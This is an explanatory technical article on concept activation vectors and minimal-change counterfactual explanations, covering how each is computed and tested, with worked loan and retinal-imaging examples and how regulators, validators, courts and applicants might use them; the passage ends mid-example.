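# Concept activation vectors and counterfactual explanations as evidence about neural networks in regulated settings

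## What are these two tools, and who asks for them?

Concept activation vectors and counterfactual explanations are two methods for explaining what a trained neural network does. People use them where someone may have to justify a decision, as a lender might to a refused applicant or a manufacturer to the assessor of a medical device. The two methods differ greatly, as an example of each shows.

A bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* to introduce the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. The applicant wants to know what would have had to be different in her case.

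The other case is a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the proliferative form). Doctors grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or the scars of earlier laser treatment. The network's inputs are pixels, none of them labelled "microaneurysm". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether those signs mattered to the network's grades. They used a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction inside the network that points from examples without a concept towards examples with it. An analyst can then measure how the score for grade 4 changes when the network's internal state shifts in the direction of, for instance, laser scars.

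### Terms

The input is whatever the model takes in, whether the entries on a loan form or the pixels of a photograph. A neural network passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers. The list that one layer produces for one input is the activation. At the end comes a raw score for each class, the logit, which the network then converts into a probability. In the notation that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, use, $f_l$ takes an input $x$ to its activation at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ takes that activation on to the logit of class $k$:

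$$\text{logit}_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$$

The formula cuts the network in two at layer $l$, and a CAV is a direction in the space of numbers at the cut.

A gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each number it depends on changes slightly. If raising the third number of an activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02, the third entry of the gradient is about 2.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches between decisions. If only income varies, the boundary may be a single figure. If income and years of employment both vary, it is typically a line, and for photographs it is a surface with too many dimensions to draw. The loan example gives one point on each side of the boundary, a refusal at £30,000 and an approval at £45,000. The applicant can treat £45,000 as the threshold only if the bank looked for the smallest change that would lead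 to approval.

The same phrase has another meaning in the construction of a CAV. An analyst trains a small linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from activations without it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) defines the CAV as the vector perpendicular to that classifier's boundary. This second boundary separates activations with laser scars from those without them, rather than one grade from the next.

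Both tools give post-hoc explanations, which describe a model's behaviour after training without changing the model. The alternative is to use a model that people can follow directly, such as a small decision tree, but Kim and colleagues pointed out that this may be costly for someone who already has a network that works well. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, lists unfaithful explanations among known limitations, along with the lack of a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

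### Where the tools differ

An analyst needs the activations of a chosen layer to build a CAV, and the gradient of a logit with respect to those activations to use it. Someone who can only submit applications and see the decisions has neither. Counterfactual methods can work with less access. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, sorts them by whether they need the model's complete internals, its gradients, or only its predictions. Query access is therefore the minimum for generating a counterfactual, but it is not the norm. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) even treats full access as the more realistic assumption for someone trying to explain a model. The person who receives the counterfactual needs no access to the model.

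A CAV analysis usually describes a whole class, whereas a counterfactual concerns one case. The analyst computes each input's concept sensitivity, which is the rate at which the class logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity. If 180 of 200 grade-4 photographs have positive sensitivity to laser scars, the score is 0.9.

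The two tools also describe a model in different terms. An analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it, and the concept need not appear among the model's inputs, labels or training data. For pictures of dumbbells, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept, taken from a search engine. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether the network encodes a concept, which the accuracy of the small classifier indicates, from whether the network uses it for the class in question, which the sensitivities address. For example, a chest X-ray network might encode the make of the scanner but never use it in a diagnosis.

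A counterfactual, by contrast, uses only the model's input features. That works well for a loan form, where "income" means much the same to everyone, but poorly for photographs, because a list of altered pixels is of little use to a doctor. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought in 2017 that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. CAVs are better suited to images than to forms. The Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Concept Activation Vectors* does list lending as a use, with debt-to-income ratio as one of the concepts. That looks like a weak case for the method, because if the ratio is already an entry on the form, the gradient for that entry gives the same kind of answer without anyone having to assemble examples.

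Finally, the two tools measure different kinds of change. Concept sensitivity is a rate of change, measured for a vanishingly small step. It can be positive both for a photograph that the network almost placed in grade 3 and for one that was never in doubt, so even a TCAV score of 1.0 does not show whether removing the laser scars would change any grade. A counterfactual does show a change of decision, but only at one point. The refused applicant does not learn how her score changed between £30,000 and £45,000.

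Most explanations in use are of a third kind, feature attribution, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the input features. Heatmaps do this for the pixels of an image, SHAP assigns each feature a share of the output, and LIME fits a simple model around a single case and uses its weights. These methods show which features counted in a prediction, but they do not translate them into an expert's concepts or identify a change that would reverse the decision.

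### Two papers from November 2017

Both ideas first appeared as preprints in the same month, from people with different concerns. Kim and colleagues, who are machine-learning researchers, were dissatisfied with heatmaps (which they call saliency maps) because users who want a conclusion about a whole class have to inspect the maps one picture at a time and cannot choose which concept the maps pick up. The researchers wanted a test that someone with little machine-learning expertise could run on any concept, without retraining the network, to get a single number for the class.

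They also had some evidence that heatmaps mislead. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into the image, so that a network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to establish which it had used. Fifty people studied heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison with TCAV was uneven, though, because the participants saw only heatmaps, while the researchers checked the TCAV scores against the known answer.

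Wachter and colleagues worked in law and computing and were taking part in a debate over the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. At the time, they read the regulation as giving people no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They doubted that a right to see inside the model would help most people anyway, since even the small network they trained for a demonstration had 941 weights. Firms, meanwhile, wanted to protect trade secrets and keep applicants from gaming the system.

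Wachter and colleagues got around this by describing how the decision depends on facts about the person, without describing the model's internal state. The idea draws on the philosophy of knowledge, where some accounts hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to model decisions, as in "If the applicant's income had been different, the model would not have returned this score." They intended such explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

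Later work has weakened the promise that counterfactuals can explain a decision without disclosing the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, notes that counterfactuals directly reveal information about the decision boundary, and that an outsider who can request enough of them can reconstruct some classes of model exactly.

### Four audiences

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies audiences from European legal texts and groups regulators, judges and auditors together. For CAVs and counterfactuals, it helps to split that group, because a supervisor and a court want different things from the same bank.

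The affected person wants to act, a need that *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, describes as recourse or contestation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accordingly think counterfactuals may suit laypeople better, and give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved had the customer's average debt been 15% lower. People may also want information that neither tool provides. *Information That Matters* (2024) reports a study in which novices asked their own questions about algorithmic systems, and stresses the relevance of information about intention.

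The firm's own validator has the opposite task of finding faults in the model, preferably before anyone uses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding and does not cover generative AI, describes "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. It mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to examine whether a model's design is sound. The validator can usually inspect the model's internals, at least when the bank built it, and so can use CAVs. In medicine, the Alan Turing Institute suggests testing whether a chest X-ray classifier responds to characteristics of tumours or to the type of scanner. Schnoor and colleagues report that practitioners increasingly present TCAV scores in regulated settings.

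A bank supervisor or product assessor needs to know how the model behaves across all the customers or patients it will be used on, and whether the firm has it under control. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include regulators, along with developers and validators, among those who need explanations of how the model works overall. They also cite insurance guidance that supervisors and auditors should get more technical detail than policyholders. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality such examiners require may conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

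A court rules on a particular dispute after the event, and the parties want opposite findings. It needs an explanation that holds up when one of them challenges it.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case that shows how an explanation useful to one audience may be of little use to another. Bob's lending model refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have been approved if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan, so the explanation was useful to her. But Bob had found another counterfactual, in which Alice identified as male and the model approved her. He withheld it, although he claimed to prefer explanations with fewer changes and so should have reported it.

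Bob's explanation to Alice was true. The model would have approved the altered application, and anyone able to query it could confirm this. But the explanation was worthless as evidence that gender played no part. Wachter and colleagues described this asymmetry in 2017. For the kinds of distance measure they considered, a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the person's treatment depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged shows nothing about whether race mattered. One true statement about the model's decision boundary may be enough for an applicant, but a supervisor looking for discrimination also needs to know about the statements the bank left out.

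Suppose the bank reports that 80% of refused applications have positive sensitivity to an interrupted career. A validator would want to look into that, but Alice could not tell from this figure whether her own application was among the 80%, or whether she would have got the loan without a career break.

In court, the choice of explanation can itself be disputed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no uniquely correct post-hoc explanation exists, so a firm can produce explanations that the other side cannot contest, even without tuning its model against a particular method. The argument is strongest when the firm picks the explanation, and weaker when an independent expert holds the model and fixes the method beforehand. Even the counterfactual that Bob withheld would not settle Alice's case. Wachter and colleagues observe that showing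 a protected attribute influenced a decision does not prove illegal discrimination, because the lender may have a justification that the law accepts.

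## How is a concept activation vector built and tested?

### From examples to a direction

The analyst first collects pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped shirts, awnings and animals for the concept of stripes. Kim and colleagues pair this concept set, $P_C$, with a set $N$ of random pictures. The analyst then picks a layer $l$, runs both sets through the network up to that layer, and records the activation $f_l(x)$ of each picture $x$. Layers of an image network usually produce a grid of numbers several channels deep, which the analyst flattens into one list. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports a list of 100,352 numbers for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image-recognition network.

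Next, the analyst fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant $b$:

$$y(x) = w \cdot f_l(x) + b$$

A positive $y$ means "concept", a negative $y$ means "random", and the boundary lies where $y$ is zero. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular (normal) to that boundary and points to the concept side. The CAV, $v_C^l$, is $w$ scaled to length 1.

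The procedure yields an arrow even if the "concept" is just a second set of random pictures. The linear classifier will usually separate the two sets perfectly, because with 100,352 weights it can fit almost any labelling of 120 pictures. To find out whether the layer encodes the concept, the analyst therefore has to measure accuracy on pictures that were not used to fit the classifier. Kim and colleagues held back a test set a third the size of the training set and compared accuracies across layers. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate towards the output. An analyst who looks only at an early layer may wrongly conclude that a network has not learned an object. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per set, because they found that accuracy stayed high above that number. Kim and colleagues used half as many for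 dumbbells.

High accuracy doesn't show which features the classifier has learned to use. One check is to sort other pictures by how closely their activations line up with the CAV. Kim and colleagues built a CAV from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. That fits the concept, but it also suggests that the CAV partly represents suits. They recommend this kind of sorting to find biases in the example pictures.

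### From a direction to a score

With the CAV in hand, the analyst computes the concept sensitivity of each input $x$ of class $k$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of a small step along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

The middle expression is the change in the logit per unit of step. The last one gives the same number without any actual step: multiply each entry of the logit's gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and add up the products. Mathematicians call this a directional derivative. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs, $X_k$, for which it is positive:

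$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in } X_k}$$

Take a layer with only two numbers. Suppose the concept pictures have an average activation of (3, 2) and the random ones an average of (1, 1). The arrow from the second average to the first is (2, 1), which becomes (0.894, 0.447) at length 1. Using that arrow as the CAV, an analyst computes sensitivities for four inputs of the class:

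| Input | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.894 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.224 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.089 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.447 | no |

For the third input, the sum is −0.2 × 0.894 + 0.6 × 0.447 = 0.089. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The first sensitivity is ten times the third, yet each adds the same amount to the score. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take size into account, but they chose the count because it is easy to read. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept with no effect on any input would score 0. This differs from the usual reading, in which a score near 1 means the concept pushes towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes away, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.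 A score of 0.5 is neutral only in the sense that small errors in the CAV will make sensitivities of zero positive about as often as negative.

Published definitions also differ in which inputs they count. Kim and colleagues use every input labelled as class $k$, including any the network misclassifies. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) defines the score over inputs that contain the concept. For laser scars and grade 4, the first definition covers all grade-4 photographs and the second covers only photographs with scars, so the two scores could differ for the same network and CAV.

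### The significance test

Since any set of pictures produces a CAV, Kim and colleagues repeat the analysis with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, while the concept pictures stay the same. Each run gives its own CAV and its own TCAV score. A concept that matters to the class should give similar scores every time. They check this with a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the average score $\bar{T}$ and 0.5 with the scatter of the scores. In its standard form, with $s_T$ for the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ for the number of runs, the statistic is

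$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{R}}$$

Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set that number at two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

The test did catch a misleading result in their own work. At one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier, dots appeared important for recognising zebras. The CAVs at that layer failed the test, and all the CAVs that passed ranked stripes as the most important texture.

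The test can show that an effect is consistent, but the analyst has to judge from the score itself whether it is large enough to matter. Suppose 500 runs give an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $t$ is about 4.5, well above the 2.2 or so needed for significance, although 0.52 is hardly different from the neutral score of 0.5. With 20 runs, the same average and standard deviation would give a $t$ of about 0.9, which is not significant.

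A correction for two hypotheses also does little to prevent false positives when an analyst runs many tests. An analyst who tries ten concepts at ten layers runs 100 tests. Even if none of the concepts had any effect, two or three of those tests would be likely to pass at a threshold of 0.025.

The test also cannot detect faults in the concept pictures, because every run uses the same ones. If every photograph of laser scars came from one clinic, all 500 classifiers could learn to recognise that clinic's camera, and the scores would still be consistent. Detecting this would require a second, independently collected set of concept pictures.

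"Significant" can also refer to two different comparisons. In slides for a talk on the method, Kim and colleagues compare a concept's scores with scores from random CAVs, but in the paper they compare them with the fixed value 0.5. Random scores average 0.5 in the long run, because swapping the two random sets used to train a CAV reverses its direction and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. But random scores can vary widely, and the test in the slides takes that variation into account, which makes it harder to pass. A validator who reads that a concept was significant should ask which comparison the analyst made.

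Repetition also makes the reported number more stable, since it is usually the average over runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* derives how quickly a CAV stabilizes as the number of random examples grows. Schnoor and colleagues propose a smoothed score for concepts whose TCAV scores remain erratic even with many random examples.

### Relative CAVs

Random pictures are a crude contrast for similar concepts. The CAVs for brown hair and black hair, for instance, point in similar directions because both partly represent hair. Kim and colleagues therefore also train classifiers to separate one concept from another. The resulting relative CAV points from black hair towards brown hair, and what the two concepts share largely cancels out. With more than two concepts, the analyst pools the alternatives, so the contrast set for stripes combines the dotted and meshed pictures. Many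 of the scores Kim and colleagues published are relative, including those for zebras and the signs of diabetic retinopathy.

Relative scores measure only how a concept compares with the others in its contrast set. A relative score of 0.9 for stripes indicates that a shift from the other textures towards stripes raises the zebra logit for most zebra images. A network that responds to any texture, but most strongly to stripes, could produce the same score. When there are only two concepts, swapping them reverses the direction of the vector, so a score of 0.9 for brown hair implies 0.1 for black hair (ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero). Both hair colours may strongly affect the network's output, but their relative scores cannot show this. A firm that reports a relative score should therefore state the contrast set along with the concept.

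### The caption experiment

A TCAV score is hard to check because nobody normally knows which concepts a network uses. Kim and colleagues tried to address this problem with the captioned pictures described earlier, which came from three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber). They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different level of caption noise. At 0% noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word such as "rabbit" instead of the right one. At 100%, the captions gave no useful information about the class.

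Kim and colleagues used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as the approximate ground truth, since it stays high only if the network has learned to use the picture. To compute the TCAV scores, they built one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions, using images in which the pixels outside the caption were randomly shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high TCAV scores for the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the picture and sometimes on the caption. Their accuracy without captions and their TCAV scores for the picture both rose as the noise increased. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores closely follow the ground truth.

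The result is encouraging, but the setting was easy. There were only two candidate concepts, they occupied different parts of the image, and the researchers could produce clean examples of each. The concepts a dermatologist uses overlap far more. The ground truth is also only approximate, because accuracy without captions shows whether the picture alone is enough for the network, not how much the network relies on the caption when both are present.

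The human study used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of heatmap, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The 50 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of class and heatmap type. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heatmaps, then rated importance on ten-point scales and their confidence on a five-point scale. Altogether, the participants saw 120 heatmaps of 60 pictures.

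Although the success rate was 52%, participants in more than half of the conditions either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one as more important. Whenever one kind of heatmap led people to the right answer, the other kind did not, so someone with both heatmaps and no ground truth could not have known which to believe. This is good evidence against relying on these two kinds of heatmap for this kind of question.

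### Choosing an estimator

Different linear classifiers can give different concept activation vectors. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default and also offers logistic regression. An SVM maximizes the gap between the two sets, with a penalty for examples on the wrong side of the boundary. Logistic regression turns $y(x)$ into a probability and finds the weights that make the observed labels most likely.

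The third option does without a classifier. The analyst averages the activations of each set and subtracts one average from the other, as in the four-input example:

$$v \propto \hat{\mu}_C - \hat{\mu}_N$$

Pahde and colleagues call the difference of means a PatternCAV. They derive it with a regression that predicts each number in the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. When the label is yes or no, the best prediction for each number depends on the gap between its average for the "yes" examples and its average for the "no" examples. Together, these gaps make up the difference of means.

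FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts from the average of all the activations, concept and random together, and takes the arrow from there to the concept average. With $n_C$ concept pictures and $n_N$ random ones, a line of algebra relates the two formulas:

$$\hat{\mu}_C - \hat{\mu}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_N}{n_C + n_N}\,(\hat{\mu}_C - \hat{\mu}_N)$$

The fraction changes only the arrow's length. In the four-input example, with sets of equal size, the overall average is (2, 1.5) and the FastCAV arrow is (1, 0.5), which scales to (0.894, 0.447) at length 1, as before. PatternCAV and FastCAV therefore give identical TCAV scores on the same pictures, so the choice that matters is between the difference of means and a classifier.

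### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

A classifier is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that separates them best may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. Pahde and colleagues attribute this difference to distractors, their term for anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a layer again has two numbers, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). Both numbers also rise and fall with the picture's brightness, which is unrelated to the concept. A classifier that used only the first number could misclassify a bright picture as showing the concept. Subtracting some of the second number from the first reduces the effect of brightness and makes the classifier more accurate. The second number therefore gets a negative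 weight, even though the concept has no effect on it.

Pahde and colleagues prove that this happens and give a formula for the size of the tilt. If brightness contributes a variance of 0.5 to each number and unrelated noise adds another 0.1, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.83), a direction 40 degrees from the concept's true direction. The difference of means stays close to (1, 0) because brightness averages out in both sets.

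The tilt can make a TCAV score badly wrong. Suppose a class's logit depends only on the second number, so that its gradient is (0, 1) for every input and the concept has no effect on the class. Along the classifier's CAV, which is (0.77, −0.64) when scaled to length 1, every input has a sensitivity of −0.64. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and an analyst would report that the concept counts strongly against the class. Repeating the analysis 500 times would not help, because every run would have roughly the same tilt. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a linear model whose output did not depend on the concept. When they rotated the distractor, the sensitivity along the SVM's CAV changed with the angle, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero.

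The scale of the activations causes a second problem. Multiplying one number in every activation by ten makes the concept's effect on that number ten times larger, but an unpenalised logistic regression then gives the number a tenth of its former weight. The concept vector's component for that number therefore shrinks when it should grow. Analysts can reduce the problem by first putting all the numbers on a common scale, but Pahde and colleagues report that this step is commonly left out.

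Evidence from real networks supports the same conclusion, though the results vary somewhat between networks. One test used generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or the wings, with all other parts chosen at random. A network can classify these birds only by using the defining part, so its TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. For two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while four kinds of classifier gave scores closer to 0.5. For a third network, ResNet18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

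In another test, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, which made networks more likely to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. If the CAV points in the right direction, the penalty should reduce the network's reliance on the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the prediction, measured by a heatmap method, fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 55% with the SVM. In the other two networks, neither method reduced it by more than three percentage points.

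Pahde and colleagues also compared each CAV with the change in activation between matched pictures with and without the concept. The difference of means was closer to that change at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets. This comparison is less independent than the other two, because it measures the CAVs against another difference between activations.

The difference of means is immune to distractors only if they are unrelated to the concept label. If the pictures of laser scars are brighter on average than the random ones, the difference of means includes brightness in full. Adding more pictures from the same source will not remove it, so the analyst has to choose random pictures that match the concept pictures in everything except the concept.

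Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are still better at deciding whether a picture contains a concept, and in their tests the SVM did separate the two sets better. This suggests using both methods in one analysis. A classifier's accuracy on new pictures can show whether the network encodes the concept, and the difference of means can give the direction for measuring whether the network uses it.

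### What the estimators cost

The difference of means also takes the least computation. For $n$ pictures and activations of length $d$, the number of operations is proportional to $nd$, because the analyst adds up each activation once. Training an SVM exactly takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The faster approximate version, which Schmalwasser and colleagues used for their comparison, passes over the data $T$ times and takes about $Tnd$ operations.

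They compared several estimators on image networks with 30 CAVs per concept. Besides the methods above, they tried ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights, and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for the way the numbers in the activation vary together. The results for two of the networks were as follows:

| Estimator | ResNet50: seconds | ResNet50: accuracy | Inception-v3: seconds | Inception-v3: accuracy |
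|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.013 | 0.95 |
| Ridge regression | 0.314 | 0.93 | 0.409 | 0.89 |
| SVM | 2.908 | 0.87 | 1.366 | 0.93 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 7.827 | 0.72 | 10.755 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 8.375 | 0.92 | 8.681 | 0.89 |

Accuracy is the share of new pictures that a method sorts correctly. Apart from discriminant analysis, the methods are about equally accurate, and none is the most accurate on both networks. Discriminant analysis probably does badly because it has to use about a hundred pictures to estimate how a hundred thousand numbers vary together.

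Speed matters because the significance test for one concept at one layer requires fitting 500 CAVs. In a larger experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues timed the layer just before the output, where an SVM took 13.8 seconds per CAV on ResNet50 and FastCAV took 0.3. At that rate, the fitting for one test takes nearly two hours with the SVM and two and a half minutes with FastCAV. For RegNetY, a network with over a million numbers at that layer, it takes about 43 hours with the SVM and 51 minutes with FastCAV. Timings depend heavily on the set-up, so the ratio is a safer guide than the absolute times. Across eight networks, FastCAV was 46 times faster on average.

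Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a drop-in replacement for the SVM. They show that the two methods give the same direction under certain assumptions, chiefly that both sets of activations follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread in every direction. They call these assumptions strong, and the brightness example violates them. Across GoogleNet's layers, both methods gave similar results for which textures matter for ladybirds, with polka dots and stripes ahead of zigzags. The directions themselves were less alike. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), averaged over layers, ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the network, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees.

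Much smaller angles can change a score. In the four-input example, turning the CAV nine degrees towards the first axis makes the third sensitivity negative and lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. Sensitivities far from zero would keep their sign, so the choice of estimator matters most for concepts with a weak influence.

On medical images, a concept that is hard to separate may be a bigger problem than the choice of estimator. Schmalwasser and colleagues also built CAVs for a chest X-ray network, using findings mentioned in radiologists' reports. FastCAV and a variant of logistic regression both reached an accuracy of 0.72, and the SVM reached 0.71, whereas the textures in the ImageNet experiments mostly gave accuracies near 0.9. A CAV that misclassifies more than a quarter of new X-rays is a weak basis for a claim about what the network has learned, even if the analyst repeats the test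 many times.

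## How is a minimal-change counterfactual computed?

Unlike a CAV, a counterfactual requires no set of examples, only one input $x$, the model $f$ and a desired output $y'$. The task is to find the nearest input that receives that output:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The constraint expresses validity, and the distance $d$ expresses proximity. The analyst has to decide how to measure distance and which changed inputs count as possible, because the model doesn't determine either.

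### The objective and the distance

Wachter and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty, so that one formula covers both aims:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The prediction term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target $y'$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that gap counts. The analyst finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to $y'$. Some formulations weight the distance instead, including the one in Domnich's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (2025). In those formulations, a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller change to the input.

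For the distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature $k$ by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD of income is the median distance of people's incomes from the median income. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90 (in thousands of pounds), the median is 30, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60, and the MAD is 10. If the top earner made 900 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 10, while the standard deviation would rise from about 25 to about 349. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD puts pounds and missed payments on a common scale. It also makes a change of a given size count for less if the feature varies widely across the data.

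### The loan example

Suppose the bank that refused the applicant with an income of £30,000 uses this model, with income in thousands and approval at zero or above:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{income} - \text{missed payments} - 3.5$$

She has missed one payment, so her score is 3 − 1 − 3.5 = −1.5. An income of 45 would bring it to zero, and so would an income of 35 with no missed payment. Which of these is nearer depends on the MADs. If the MAD of missed payments is 1, the distances are:

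| MAD of income | Income 45 | Income 35, no missed payment | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.63 | the second |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | neither |
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.42 | the first |

The applicant and the model are the same in every row, and only the population used to calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD) differs. A bank that calculated the MAD from all its customers could therefore give the applicant a different explanation from one that used only recent applicants. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the analyst has to substitute another figure because the formula divides by the MAD.

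The MAD also does not measure how much effort a change takes. Age varies widely among applicants, so a change in age adds little to the distance, although nobody can choose to be ten years older.

Adding up absolute changes tends to produce sparse counterfactuals. With an income MAD of 12, one unit of distance raises the score by 1.2 if it is used to change income and by 1 if it is used to change missed payments, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. Squared distance penalizes large changes disproportionately, so spreading the change across features reduces the total. With MADs of 10 for income and 1 for missed payments, the closest counterfactual then has an income of 37.5 and a quarter of a missed payment.

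### Gradient descent

Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on fixed examples. Wachter and colleagues use the same technique but keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. The analyst picks a starting input, calculates the gradient of the objective with respect to it, moves every feature a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats until the objective stops improving. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a common version of gradient descent, but found that any optimiser capable of training the network worked about equally well.

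In the loan example, suppose that only income can vary, with a MAD of 10 and a target score of 0. At $\lambda = 1$ the objective is lowest at an income of 40, where the score is still −0.5. The best income rises to 44.5 at $\lambda = 10$ and 44.95 at $\lambda = 100$. It gets closer to 45 as $\lambda$ grows but stays below it, because near the target, moving further adds more to the distance term than it removes from the squared penalty. An applicant who earned £44,950 would therefore be refused. A bank that uses this formula should set the target score slightly above the threshold, and should run the model on the final counterfactual before sending it.

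Running the network on a candidate counterfactual is an easy way to establish with certainty that it produces the desired output, but gradient descent can't guarantee that the candidate is the nearest one that does. The objective being minimized can have many local minima, points where every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, which makes a poor answer less likely but can't prove that the answer is the nearest. A failed search also doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists.

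### Law students and diabetes patients

Their first demonstration used a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). A prediction of 0 means an average grade. For five students, they asked what would have to change to make the prediction 0.

With a plain squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This removed the invalid race values but left a GPA of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so the unscaled distance counted large changes in GPA as small.

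Dividing by the MAD and adding absolute changes gave usable answers, with GPA unchanged for all five:

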